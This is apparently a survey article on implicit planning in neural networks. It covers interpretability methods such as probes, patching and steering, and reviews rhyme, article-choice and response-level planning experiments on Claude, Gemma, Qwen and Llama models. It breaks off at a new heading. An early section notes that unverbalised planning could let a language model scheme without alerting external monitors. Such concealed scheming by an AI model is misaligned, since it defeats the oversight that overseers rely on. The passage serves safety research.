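# Implicit planning in neural networks that have no explicit planning hierarchy

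## What would count as planning in a network that has no planner?

Implicit planning happens in a neural network's hidden activations, without a plan written in the network's output or an external search program. Researchers have looked for it in language models, in networks that play chess and in agents that solve box-pushing puzzles. These networks have no built-in planning module, but they might still plan, because engineers do not write a network's procedures. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that Claude, the company's language model, learns its own strategies during training, and that its developers do not understand how it does most of what it does.

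### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the most common kind of model learns by next-token prediction, which means predicting the token most likely to follow a stretch of text. It writes one token at a time, adding each to the text before predicting the next.

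The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each change it a little. The largest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers. The numbers a network computes as it processes an input are its activations. A forward pass is one complete run, from the input tokens to the probabilities for the next token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) distinguishes attention, which moves information from one token position to another, from the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes information within a single position.

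Attention in a language model lets each position use information from earlier positions but not later ones. So if a model works out anything about a word before writing it, the result must be stored in activations at an earlier position. It can then affect the word through attention from later positions or by changing the words in between.

Chess networks can share this design. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero. In this network, the 64 squares of the board take the place of tokens, and attention runs between squares in both directions.

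### Flat networks and hierarchical planners

A flat network is not designed with a slow level that sets subgoals and a fast level that carries them out. When a chatbot drafts an email, for example, the same layers run for every token, whether the token starts an argument or closes a bracket.

A hierarchical planner does have that division. Its upper level chooses subgoals over long stretches of time, and its lower level chooses the actions that reach them. In a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, one program can decide which room to clean next while another turns the wheels to get there without hitting the table legs. The planning horizon is how far ahead the planner considers. A horizon of five steps may cover the whole house if each step is a subgoal, but less than the length of a rug if each step is a wheel movement.

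Designers can set a fixed limit on how far ahead the upper level of a planning hierarchy searches. But both levels usually contain trained networks, and if trained networks can plan without being designed to, the limit may restrict only the designed search while the parts around it still take account of a more distant future. A similar concern applies to networks without such a hierarchy. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that unverbalised planning could let a language model scheme without alerting external monitors. How serious both concerns are depends on whether implicit planning occurs and how far ahead it reaches, and neither can be measured without first defining what counts as planning.

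### Four things that pass for planning

The weakest claim is that a network's present activations carry some information about what it will output later. This can happen without any preparation for that output. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two explanations. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at the present token that is useless for the present prediction but helps with later ones. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, whatever best serves the present prediction also happens to serve later ones. For example, recognising that a text is a recipe can help a model predict both the next word and the tenth without any planning.

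*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested the two explanations on Gemma 2, an open model from Google. The researchers trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five positions ahead, then checked which of the model's features the map relied on. It relied less on pre-cached features than on features that directly served the immediate prediction. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But the result is a correlation over general text, so it applies more to ordinary prose than to tasks that force a model to prepare.

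Lookahead is a stronger claim because it means the network uses a representation of a later move, state or word to decide the present one. Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela does this in certain difficult positions. They do not claim that it searches, which would mean generating several possible continuations, evaluating them and choosing among them. Their experiments followed a single line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, has since reported evidence that the same network considers several move sequences. That is closer to search, but a network could represent alternatives without evaluating them to choose one.

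Behaviour can also look far-sighted without involving planning. A chess network might fork two pieces with a knight because positions with that geometry tended to go well in training, without representing the capture that follows. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Agents of its type have no explicit model of their environment, yet they outperform MuZero, which searches over a learned model of its environment, and they improve when they get extra computing time before acting. Bush and colleagues thought learned heuristics might still explain all this, so they set three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

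A bad move is also poor evidence that a network did not look ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that Leela "forgets" and attributes the failures to learned priors that override lookahead, not to a failure of lookahead itself.

### Forward and backward planning

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides planning in language models into forward and backward planning. Forward planning means creating representations at earlier positions that encode properties of goal tokens at later positions. Backward planning means using those representations to generate the tokens in between. Planning is successful when the early representation helps cause the model to produce the goal and the intermediate tokens make the goal more likely.

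Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning causally and require both forward and backward planning. Given an input of *n* tokens, forward planning requires an internal representation of some token or concept *t* that causes the model to output *t* at position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1, so predicting the next token does not qualify. Backward planning requires the same representation to also cause the model to write a context into which *t* fits.

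Their main example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". A model about to write "accountant" needs to write "an" first, whereas "therapist" would need "a". If a representation of "accountant" is active before the article and causes both the article and the noun, the model has planned one word ahead. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", by contrast, the model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the representation meets the forward condition and probably fails the backward one.

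A model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is a clearer example of a network that doesn't plan. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, could probably predict many of its later tokens because the sequence is predictable. The model still isn't planning, since no step depends on a later goal.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn similar ideas into a test. A feature inside the network must point towards a future token. Subtracting that feature at an early position must change the next token, change at least one token on the way and remove the future token from the output. If the feature matters only immediately before the token appears, they call it improvisation. They use a "can't say" category when the target already appears in the prompt or the subtraction turns the output into nonsense. Their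 test is looser than the licensing condition in one respect, since it requires intermediate words to change but doesn't require the original words to suit the target better than the replacements do.

None of these language-model definitions requires the model to compare alternatives. Backward planning is a form of lookahead, and a model could do it while considering only one candidate. Bush and colleagues apply a higher standard to their puzzle agent because they require evaluation, so two papers can both report "planning" and have shown rather different things.

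### How researchers look inside

**Probes.** To train a probe, researchers record activations on many inputs, label each recording with what the network went on to do, and fit a classifier to predict the label. A linear probe computes a score $l_k = w_k^{\top} g$ for each possible answer $k$, where $g$ is the vector of activations and $w_k$ is a learned vector of weights, and predicts the answer with the highest score. Because a probe might solve the problem itself, Jenner and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a randomly initialised copy of Leela, where it reached 15% accuracy, against 92% on the real network. Bush and colleagues compared their probes with probes that saw only the raw puzzle board. For agents that navigate a grid, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) has the decoder produce the whole route at once,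 because a decoder can otherwise fill in a weakly specified route with simple guesses about how paths continue.

Another control accounts for how predictable ordinary text is. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on ordinary passages and found that the probes predicted tokens eight positions ahead about as well as a baseline that used only token frequencies. A probe that does much better at that distance on a special task has therefore detected something specific to the task.

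**The logit lens.** A language model ends each forward pass by converting its last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist (2020) introduced in *interpreting GPT*, applies that conversion to a vector from a middle layer, which roughly shows what the model would output if it stopped there. The lens needs no training, but nostalgebraist warned that it reveals only some of what the activations hold. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found it unreliable on models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and hard to interpret even where it seems to work, because a network's representations change from layer to layer.

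**Ablation** means removing a component, usually by setting its activation to zero, and seeing what goes wrong. Any network gets worse if enough of it is missing, so the result needs a control. Hanna and Ameisen, for instance, also ablated randomly chosen features and found little effect.

In **activation patching**, a researcher runs the network on a "clean" input and on a "corrupted" one that differs in some detail, then repeats the clean run with a single activation copied from the corrupted run. If the output shifts, that activation carried information about the detail, and the output depended on it. The corruption must be chosen carefully, because two very different inputs will differ almost everywhere in the network, and the result won't be evidence about lookahead in particular. Jenner and colleagues made small random changes to chess positions and kept those that altered Leela's top-ranked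 move but barely affected a weaker version of the network. Such changes presumably matter for reasons that shallow pattern-matching misses.

**Steering.** Instead of copying an activation, the researcher adds a chosen vector to it. Maar and colleagues build theirs from averages. They take the mean activation at one position over prompts of one category, subtract the mean over prompts of another, multiply the difference by 1.5 and add it at a single token:

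$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{target}} - \bar{x}_{\text{original}})$$

If steering at one position changes a word several tokens later, that is evidence that something at that position can control the word. The position where steering works best is harder to interpret. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, steered small open models and found the effect concentrated at the last token of the prompt, right next to the output. When Jacopin injected random features and measured the effect on their own associated words, 25 of 30 also peaked there, though the effects were far smaller in absolute terms. The peak therefore partly reflects where an added vector has the shortest path to the output.

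**Transcoder feature circuits.** Single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to read. A transcoder is a second, more legible network that imitates an MLP. It takes the MLP's input $h$ and computes

$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

where $\tilde{h}'$ approximates the MLP's output and training keeps almost every entry of $z$ at zero. Each entry is a feature. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used have 163,840 of them per layer, and a researcher labels a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. With transcoders standing in for the MLPs, and the attention patterns held fixed, an algorithm calculates how much each feature directly adds to every later feature and to the output. The resulting graph is the feature circuit.

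The graph describes the stand-in, which is an imperfect copy of the original model. Lindsey and colleagues, who use a variant that spans several layers, add error terms to cover the mismatch and treat their graphs as hypotheses, which they test by intervening in the original model. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because attention is held fixed, the graph also cannot explain why the model attended where it did. Jacopin acknowledges that his own study would miss a plan held in features that his search did not find.

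| Method | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations contain information about a later output | That the network uses the information; without a baseline, that the probe did not work it out itself |
| Logit lens | A middle layer already favours certain tokens | That a token it does not show has no representation there |
| Ablation | The output depends on a component | What information the component holds |
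| Activation patching | The output depends on information at that place that differs between the two inputs | That the information concerns the future, unless the inputs isolate it |
| Steering | Activations at that place can push the output in a chosen direction | That the network works this way when left alone |
| Feature circuit | A detailed hypothesis about the steps behind one output | That the original network takes those steps, until interventions confirm it |

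### Decodable and used

The gap between the first row of the table and the rest is wide in practice. Hanna and Ameisen measured it on a task that earlier researchers had cited as evidence of planning. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. A probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict which of four common animals would appear. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, was 0.6 to 0.7 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, near 0.6 for two of the Qwen-3 models, and below 0.5 for the other models.

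Then they patched that last token, replacing its activations in every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the probe had found what determined the animal, the other animal should have appeared. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they patched, and mostly the original animal did not change. The sentences also gave little sign of preparation. For example, a "small, curious" creature could be a fox or almost any other animal. The patch covered only one position, so earlier parts of the prompt may still have carried the original animal through. Even so, the information that the probe read at that token had little effect on which animal appeared. Ma and Rui found the same pattern in rhyming verse, where most models they tested barely depended on information that a probe could read at the line break.

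Sometimes a model represents information that would improve its choices but doesn't use it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three open language models navigate a 5 × 5 grid, seeing only the neighbouring cells at each step. A linear probe on the activations ranked the four possible moves by the length of the path each would leave to the goal, given the map revealed so far. It got the order right even where a known obstacle forced a detour and straight-line reasoning would fail. Yet in 34% to 58% of the states, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in fewer than 2%.

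A failed intervention along a probe's direction is weak evidence that the network ignores what the probe found, because the network may act on that information through a different direction from the one where the probe reads it most easily. In Luo and colleagues' follow-up, steering along the probe's own direction had limited and inconsistent effects. They then built a steering vector from the way activations naturally shift when the values of the available actions differ, and this moved the models' choices more reliably, especially in later layers. On a simulated shopping task, it raised one model's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452.

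## Does a language model choose its rhyme before it writes the line?

Much of the evidence that language models plan comes from rhyming couplets. The first line determines the sound that the second must end on, but not the word, and the rest of the second line has to lead sensibly to that word. A model could improvise most of the line and choose a rhyming word only when it reaches the end. Or it could pick a candidate word before it starts the line and write towards it. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so to tell them apart, researchers have to examine the model's activations and see what happens when they change them.

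### The rabbit at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced the feature circuit for "rabbit", they found important parts of it at the line break, a token the model processes before writing any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, with features for rhyme and meaning combining at the last word to produce "rabbit".

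The circuit starts at "it", the last word of the first line. Features active there activate features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et", which in turn activate features at the line break for particular words, including "rabbit" and "habit". Other features promote words that contain the "ab" sound of "grab". At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features from the line break feed into another group of features, which make "rabbit" the likely next token. So the model had at least two candidate words active before it began the second line. Having multiple candidates is part of search, but the experiments don't show that the model compared the lines the two words would lead to.

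The "rabbit" features also affected the words in between. Lindsey and colleagues computed a second circuit, for the word "like", and found that the "rabbit" features promoted a group of comparison features, which tend to be active just before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose a transition that suited "habit" instead and produced lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also had the model rewrite the whole line 500 times under each intervention, and found that it planned backward, changing the structure of the line to fit the new ending.

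"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tested where the plan sat by suppressing the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and adding one for "green", taken from another poem, at one token position at a time. The last word changed only when the change was made at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" led the model to end its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "There once was a bot named Claude", for example, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green" with the "green" feature and "Who loved to chat like a rabbit" with the "rabbit" feature. Neither ending rhymes with "Claude", so the injection overrode the rhyme. One line printed as a success ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" feature represents the animal as well as the word.

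The 70% measures how well a plan works once researchers have put it there, not how often the model forms one by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either their transcoder has no features for some of the planned words, or the model doesn't always plan, and we can't tell which from their data.

### Steering open models at one token

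Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these experiments on Haiku, because the company keeps the model's weights private. Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They counted base models separately from instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow instructions. They used the averaged steering vectors described earlier instead of transcoders.

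The researchers chose ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 lines per family to compute the steering vectors and the other 20 to test them. For each test line, they sampled 50 second lines. They added the vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and used whichever position and layer worked best.

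In almost every model, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model had produced the correct one. Only two base models, which rhymed poorly even without steering, fell well short. Steering often changed the middle of the line as well. Without steering, for example, Gemma 2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

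These models seem to represent the sound of the rhyme more strongly than any particular word. Maar and colleagues also tried to steer the models between "night" and "light", which rhyme. On the one line they tested, they could change the probability of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word may need a larger model, such as Haiku.

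In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers also traced how the rhyme gets into the second line. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which each move information between tokens in their own way. The researchers steered the model at the line break and looked for where this changed the next word in the second line. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the unsteered model wrote "And stood for years, enduring". At that point, the most likely continuation was "every trick" without steering and "sun and rain" with it. They then ran the model without steering, but replaced the outputs of two attention heads with those from the steered run.

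To measure the effect, they used the difference *d* between the model's scores for the first token of the steered continuation and the first token of the unsteered one. The share of the steering effect that the two heads recover is

$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{unsteered}}}{d_{\text{steered}} - d_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

In the brick couplet, *d* was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 with the two heads patched, so patching recovered 89% of the effect. Across four couplets, this share ranged from 59% to 93%. Both heads attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second, but they have a substantial effect at only a few positions, usually late in the line. The sample is small, and the researchers picked positions where steering had a large effect.

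### Where the rhyme sits

How strongly these results support planning depends on which token the researchers steered. Steering the last word of the first line should work on any model that can rhyme, even one that only improvises, because it may only change which rhyme the model has been asked for. If researchers change the activations at "wing" to resemble those at "light", the model is in much the same position as if the user had typed "light". When an improvising model reaches the end of the second line, it will look back, find that sound and rhyme with it.

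Steering the rhyme at the line break gives better evidence of a stored plan than steering it at the last word before the break. The line break has no sound of its own, so if it holds information about the rhyme, the model must have put it there, and if changing that information changes the ending, later tokens depend on it. Maar and colleagues could steer all their models at the last word, typically in the lower layers. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, where it worked slightly less well than at the last word.

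Ma and Rui looked for the rhyme at both positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the word a model would end the couplet with. The line break is about eight tokens before that word. At that distance, their probes on ordinary text did no better than predictions from token frequencies, but their probes on couplets did far better. In the largest models, the couplet probes also did better at the line break than at tokens inside the second line, even though those tokens are closer to the rhyme. In Gemma 3, the accuracy gap between the line break and the first token of the second line grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest, where 1 is perfect accuracy.

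To find out whether the models use this information, they turned to activation patching. They wrote five pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear" or "grief" and "pain". They copied activations from one prompt into the other and counted how often the model rhymed with the wrong word. When they replaced the activations in every layer at one position, the largest models gave these results:

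| Model | Wrong rhyme after patching the last word | Wrong rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

The figures for Gemma-3-27B add up to more than 100% because they come from separate runs, and because changing the last word also changes what the model copies to the line break. No other model exceeded 7% at the line break. Probes could read the rhyme there in Qwen3-32B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but those models still took it from the last word.

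Patching one layer at a time showed where in Gemma-3-27B the rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break. In the early layers, patching the last word worked well and patching the line break didn't. Around layer 30 of 62 this reversed, and patching the line break peaked at 63% in layer 33. That figure is rough because the test used only five pairs of prompts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%, and individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui repeated the test with steering vectors, which need much more data, and found the same reversal, with success rates of 85% to 95% at the line break.

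They traced the move to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching the top one, two or three had almost no effect, but patching all five produced the wrong rhyme in 46% of cases. A stricter experiment isolated the path from the last word through these heads to the line break and reached 57%, about 90% of the 63% peak. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect. These five heads carry the rhyme to the line break, which is the first half of its route. In a different model, Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two heads that carry it through the second half, from the end of the first line into the second.

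Ma and Rui report that Gemma-3-27B is the only model they tested that uses the rhyme at the line break. Gemma 2 9B, which they didn't test, also responds at the line break, while a 70-billion-parameter model doesn't, so size alone can't explain the difference. Maar and colleagues found a further hint in a feature of Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". The feature is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, where no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't especially active at the line break. Nobody has yet explained why some models store the rhyme there.

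Jacopin found that even random features work best at the last token of the prompt, which is the line break in many of these experiments. This is a reason for caution, but proximity to the output can't be the whole explanation, because steering at the line break did little in the Qwen and Llama models, where the line break is just as close.

Even Gemma 3 27B can apparently take the rhyme from either the line break or the last word before it. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to both, the model couldn't do the task well. With only one blocked, it still rhymed and planned well, although its second lines led to the rhyme most reliably when nothing was blocked. The "handoff" that Ma and Rui describe therefore seems to leave the rhyme information available at the last word too.

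### Does the line lead to the rhyme?

Where a model stores the rhyme doesn't determine whether it plans the line. A model could store the rhyme at the line break and ignore it until the final word, or store nothing useful there and still choose each word to suit the rhyme by looking back at the first line. Ma and Rui counted only whether the last word rhymed, and their prompts already contained the first three words of the second line. Their results therefore provide little evidence about backward planning, which concerns how the rhyme affects the words before it.

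Maar and colleagues tested whether a line's wording leads to its rhyme. They took second lines that a model had written, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the model to supply that word again. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", a model no longer has "brick" to rhyme with. If it still tends to write "trick", or another word with that sound, the remaining words must make that rhyme likely. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often other rhyme families appeared. Lines written while a model was steered toward a new rhyme produced that rhyme almost as often as ordinary lines produced their own.

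The steered lines are the more convincing evidence. The first line stays the same in both conditions, so its topic can't explain why the second line now leads to a different sound. But the words in a rhyme family can share imagery, as "light", "night" and "bright" do, and an average over lines that end in such words may carry some of that imagery along with the sound. Steering could then change the rhyme by changing what the line is about, since a model that starts writing about light will often end on "light" without having planned to.

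Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about the Qwen-3 models. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had the models write a second line for each. Even the 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme only about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted. They then traced circuits for the second lines that did rhyme and found little sign of planning at the start of the line in the larger models. Towards the end of the line, features that respond to the approaching end of a line of verse become active. These features make the model attend back to the end of the first line, which brings the rhyme sound into the second line just in time for the last word.

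The researchers tested this account by changing those features. Boosting them near the start of the second line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens early, sometimes several times, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing them in the same models cut rhyming accuracy to below 20% on couplets the models had previously got right. These results suggest that the models choose their rhymes late.

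Hanna and Ameisen also steered the models towards a new rhyme by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosting those from a couplet with another sound. The largest model switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so the features control a word several tokens later, which is forward planning. The words in between changed more than they would have from random sampling, but they didn't lead up to the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original line and from the steered line, then had the model complete each while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often for both. When it completed the steered line without further steering, it used the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

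Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models, so the disagreement probably comes from the tests. When Hanna and Ameisen asked for the last word, the model had another source for the rhyme, either the steering or the original first line, which would make a weak influence from the second line hard to detect. The regeneration test removes the first line, so it can detect a weak influence. But it also counts preparation that begins very late. If a model writes "in the" just before "night", the line leads to the rhyme, but the model may have planned only two words ahead.

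Hanna and Ameisen found some planning of this kind. In a few couplets from the larger models, a feature for a specific word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they boosted such features while the models continued fragments of simple children's stories, the models sometimes built a phrase around the word. For example, "saw a cat and started to follow it" became "saw a cat in the night". Larger models did this more often, though the effect was sensitive to how strongly the features were boosted. The couplet experiments on open models support planning over a short phrase better than planning over a whole line. The rewritten lines in Haiku are still the best evidence for planning over a line.

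### Articles and verbs

Grammar allows a simpler test. Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 descriptions of professions and objects, like the earlier "Someone who handles financial records is", and recorded whether the Qwen-3 models chose "a" or "an". Every model was good at "a", which is more common in English, but the two smallest models always chose "a". The smallest model to correctly choose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it had 14 billion parameters. The middle sizes scored in between.

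In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for "accountant" was active at the word "is", before the model had written the article, and it fed features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen searched automatically for such features across the whole dataset. When they set these features to zero, the models chose "an" less reliably. When they multiplied the features by five on examples that a model had got wrong, it chose "an" far more often. Neither change had much effect where the right answer was "a", presumably because the models choose "a" by default unless something promotes another word.

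Most of the "accountant" feature's influence on "an" must pass through intermediate features, such as those for writing "an", rather than come directly from a resemblance to the vector for "an". When the researchers changed the planning features while holding all the others fixed, the effects shrank considerably. A harder possibility to rule out is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, so that choosing the article is just the start of writing it. Hanna and Ameisen answer this objection with a second task, in which the model completes sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The model has to choose "is" or "are" before it writes the number, and it is unlikely to treat "is 1" as a single word.

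The 8-billion-parameter model was already perfect on this task. The smaller models could do the subtraction, but they often failed to use the result in time and wrote that there "are 1 dog". The models did worse on a Spanish version, in which the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la". No model correctly chose "la" more than 60% of the time, and changing the few planning features the researchers could find had little effect. Models seem to acquire the ability to plan separately for each task. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models learn to plan only once they have used up simpler ways of reducing their training error.

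Maar and colleagues found signs of the same planning in much smaller models. They paired nouns such as "eye" and "heart", wrote questions with those answers, and steered the models from one noun towards the other at the end of the question. In all 23 models, steering towards "heart" made that answer more common and shifted the article from "an" to "a". The result is weakened by the fact that they measured a change in frequency, which can occur in a model that often gets the article wrong. And because the two nouns in each pair took different articles, the steering vector may have contained information about the article itself. The tests with separate features on Qwen-3 deal with this problem more directly.

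In a smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B, Maar and colleagues tried to separate steering's effect on the verb from its effect on the answer. They asked questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and steered at the question mark. When the true answer was 3, steering towards 1 changed the number in only 9% of cases, though on the question about keys it produced "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. They also typed "is" into the answer without steering, and the model never followed it with "1". So when steering did change the number, it wasn't just because the verb had changed. Steering in the opposite direction changed "is" to "are" in 53% of cases but never changed the number, so there the vector must have acted on the verb without replacing the answer.

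That control may not carry over to other models. When Hanna and Ameisen gave the two largest Qwen-3 models they tested a wrong "is", the models tended to write "1" after it. Changing the verb alone could therefore change the number in those models, so if steering changed both, it would be harder to show that the model had planned the answer first.

### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has repeated the rabbit experiment on a later Claude model with a tool that turns activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained two copies of a language model together. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction.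 After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The researchers applied the tool to Claude Opus 4.6 at the line break after "grab it". The description mentioned a rabbit again and again, and "habit" appeared in it as well. They then edited the text, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and took the difference, Δ, as a steering direction. At the line break only, they replaced the model's activation *h* with

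$$h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

where α sets the strength. With α high enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers, and one completion read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that the edit didn't give the model a fully coherent new plan. They suggest the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may have been reconstructed badly by the tool.

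The description alone would have been poor evidence, because the tool is itself a language model and can guess. Given a carrot and the need for a rhyme with "grab it", it might well produce "rabbit" on its own. It also produces false details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example in which the tool described a text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. The steering result is stronger evidence because it shows that something in the description corresponds to a direction that affects the rhyme.

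The newer model, Opus 4.6, may also have memorized the couplet's second line during training. The couplet had been public since March 2025, and the unsteered model completed it with exactly the line that Haiku had written. If it had memorized that line, "rabbit" at the line break would partly reflect recall of a known text. An unpublished couplet would have been a better test.

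## How far ahead do language models plan in ordinary text and reasoning?

A rhyming couplet must end on a particular sound, but most text has no such requirement, so a model may have little to prepare, or it may prepare something less specific than a word, such as a topic. Researchers have measured the planning horizon in tokens, reasoning steps, story events, paragraphs and whole responses. The longest reported horizons come from studies that only decode information from activations, and these estimates tend to shrink when researchers add controls.

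### What the prompt gives away

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made the broadest claim. They trained probes to predict properties of a model's whole response from the activations that produce its first token. These properties included the response's length, the number of steps in a maths solution, the animal in a story, the option chosen after an explanation, and whether the answer would be correct. The main tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The probes beat chance on every property, even on datasets they weren't trained on. They also predicted response length much better than the models did when asked to estimate it.

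Dong and colleagues concluded that models plan at least part of a response as soon as they have read the prompt. But they defined response planning as any non-trivial success by a probe at predicting properties of the response, and many of those properties depend on the question. A hard maths problem takes more steps, and a hard medical question is more likely to get a wrong answer. A probe could therefore succeed from the model's representation of the question alone, even if the model has planned none of its response. Comparing the probe with random guessing doesn't rule this out.

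Dong and colleagues leave open whether the information they decoded influences the response. The information about the story's animal mostly doesn't seem to influence it, since Hanna and Ameisen's patching experiment, described earlier, used the same kind of story prompt and rarely changed the animal.

The probes' accuracy also varied during the response, starting high, falling in the middle and rising again towards the end. Dong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model outlines, then writes locally, then refines. But the dip is hard to interpret because they trained these probes on activations from the prompt, which may store the same information differently from activations in the middle of a response.

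### The next paragraph

*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) tried to decode the next paragraph of a text from Llama 3.2 3B's activations at the preceding paragraph break. One method copied the activations into a second run of the model with an otherwise blank prompt and let it write. The other trained a linear map from the activations to a vector that a separate program could convert into text.

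The researchers scored the results by their similarity in meaning to the real paragraph, where 1 is a perfect match. A blank prompt alone scored 0.20, the copied activations 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. The model scored 0.50 when it saw the first five tokens of the real paragraph and 0.82 when it saw all the preceding text. So the break holds roughly as much information about the paragraph as its first five tokens. Most of that information concerns the topic. The linear map produced text on a related or closer subject 76% of the time, but matched details with supporting facts only 3% of the time. When the researchers tried to decode an outline of the whole response from the end of the prompt, they recovered little beyond its general subject.

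Information about the next topic also appears late. In Gemma 2 9B, researchers decoded the tokens around the break in 20 texts that moved from one topic to another. Similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The model seems to start working on the next topic only when it reaches the break.

The copying method is an intervention, and it shows that these activations can produce the topic in a model that has no other information about it. It doesn't show that the original run depended on them, because in that run the model could also use the prompt. Choosing the paragraph's first word also requires information about the topic, so the model may compute these activations only to predict that word, as in the breadcrumbs explanation.

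### The next event in a story

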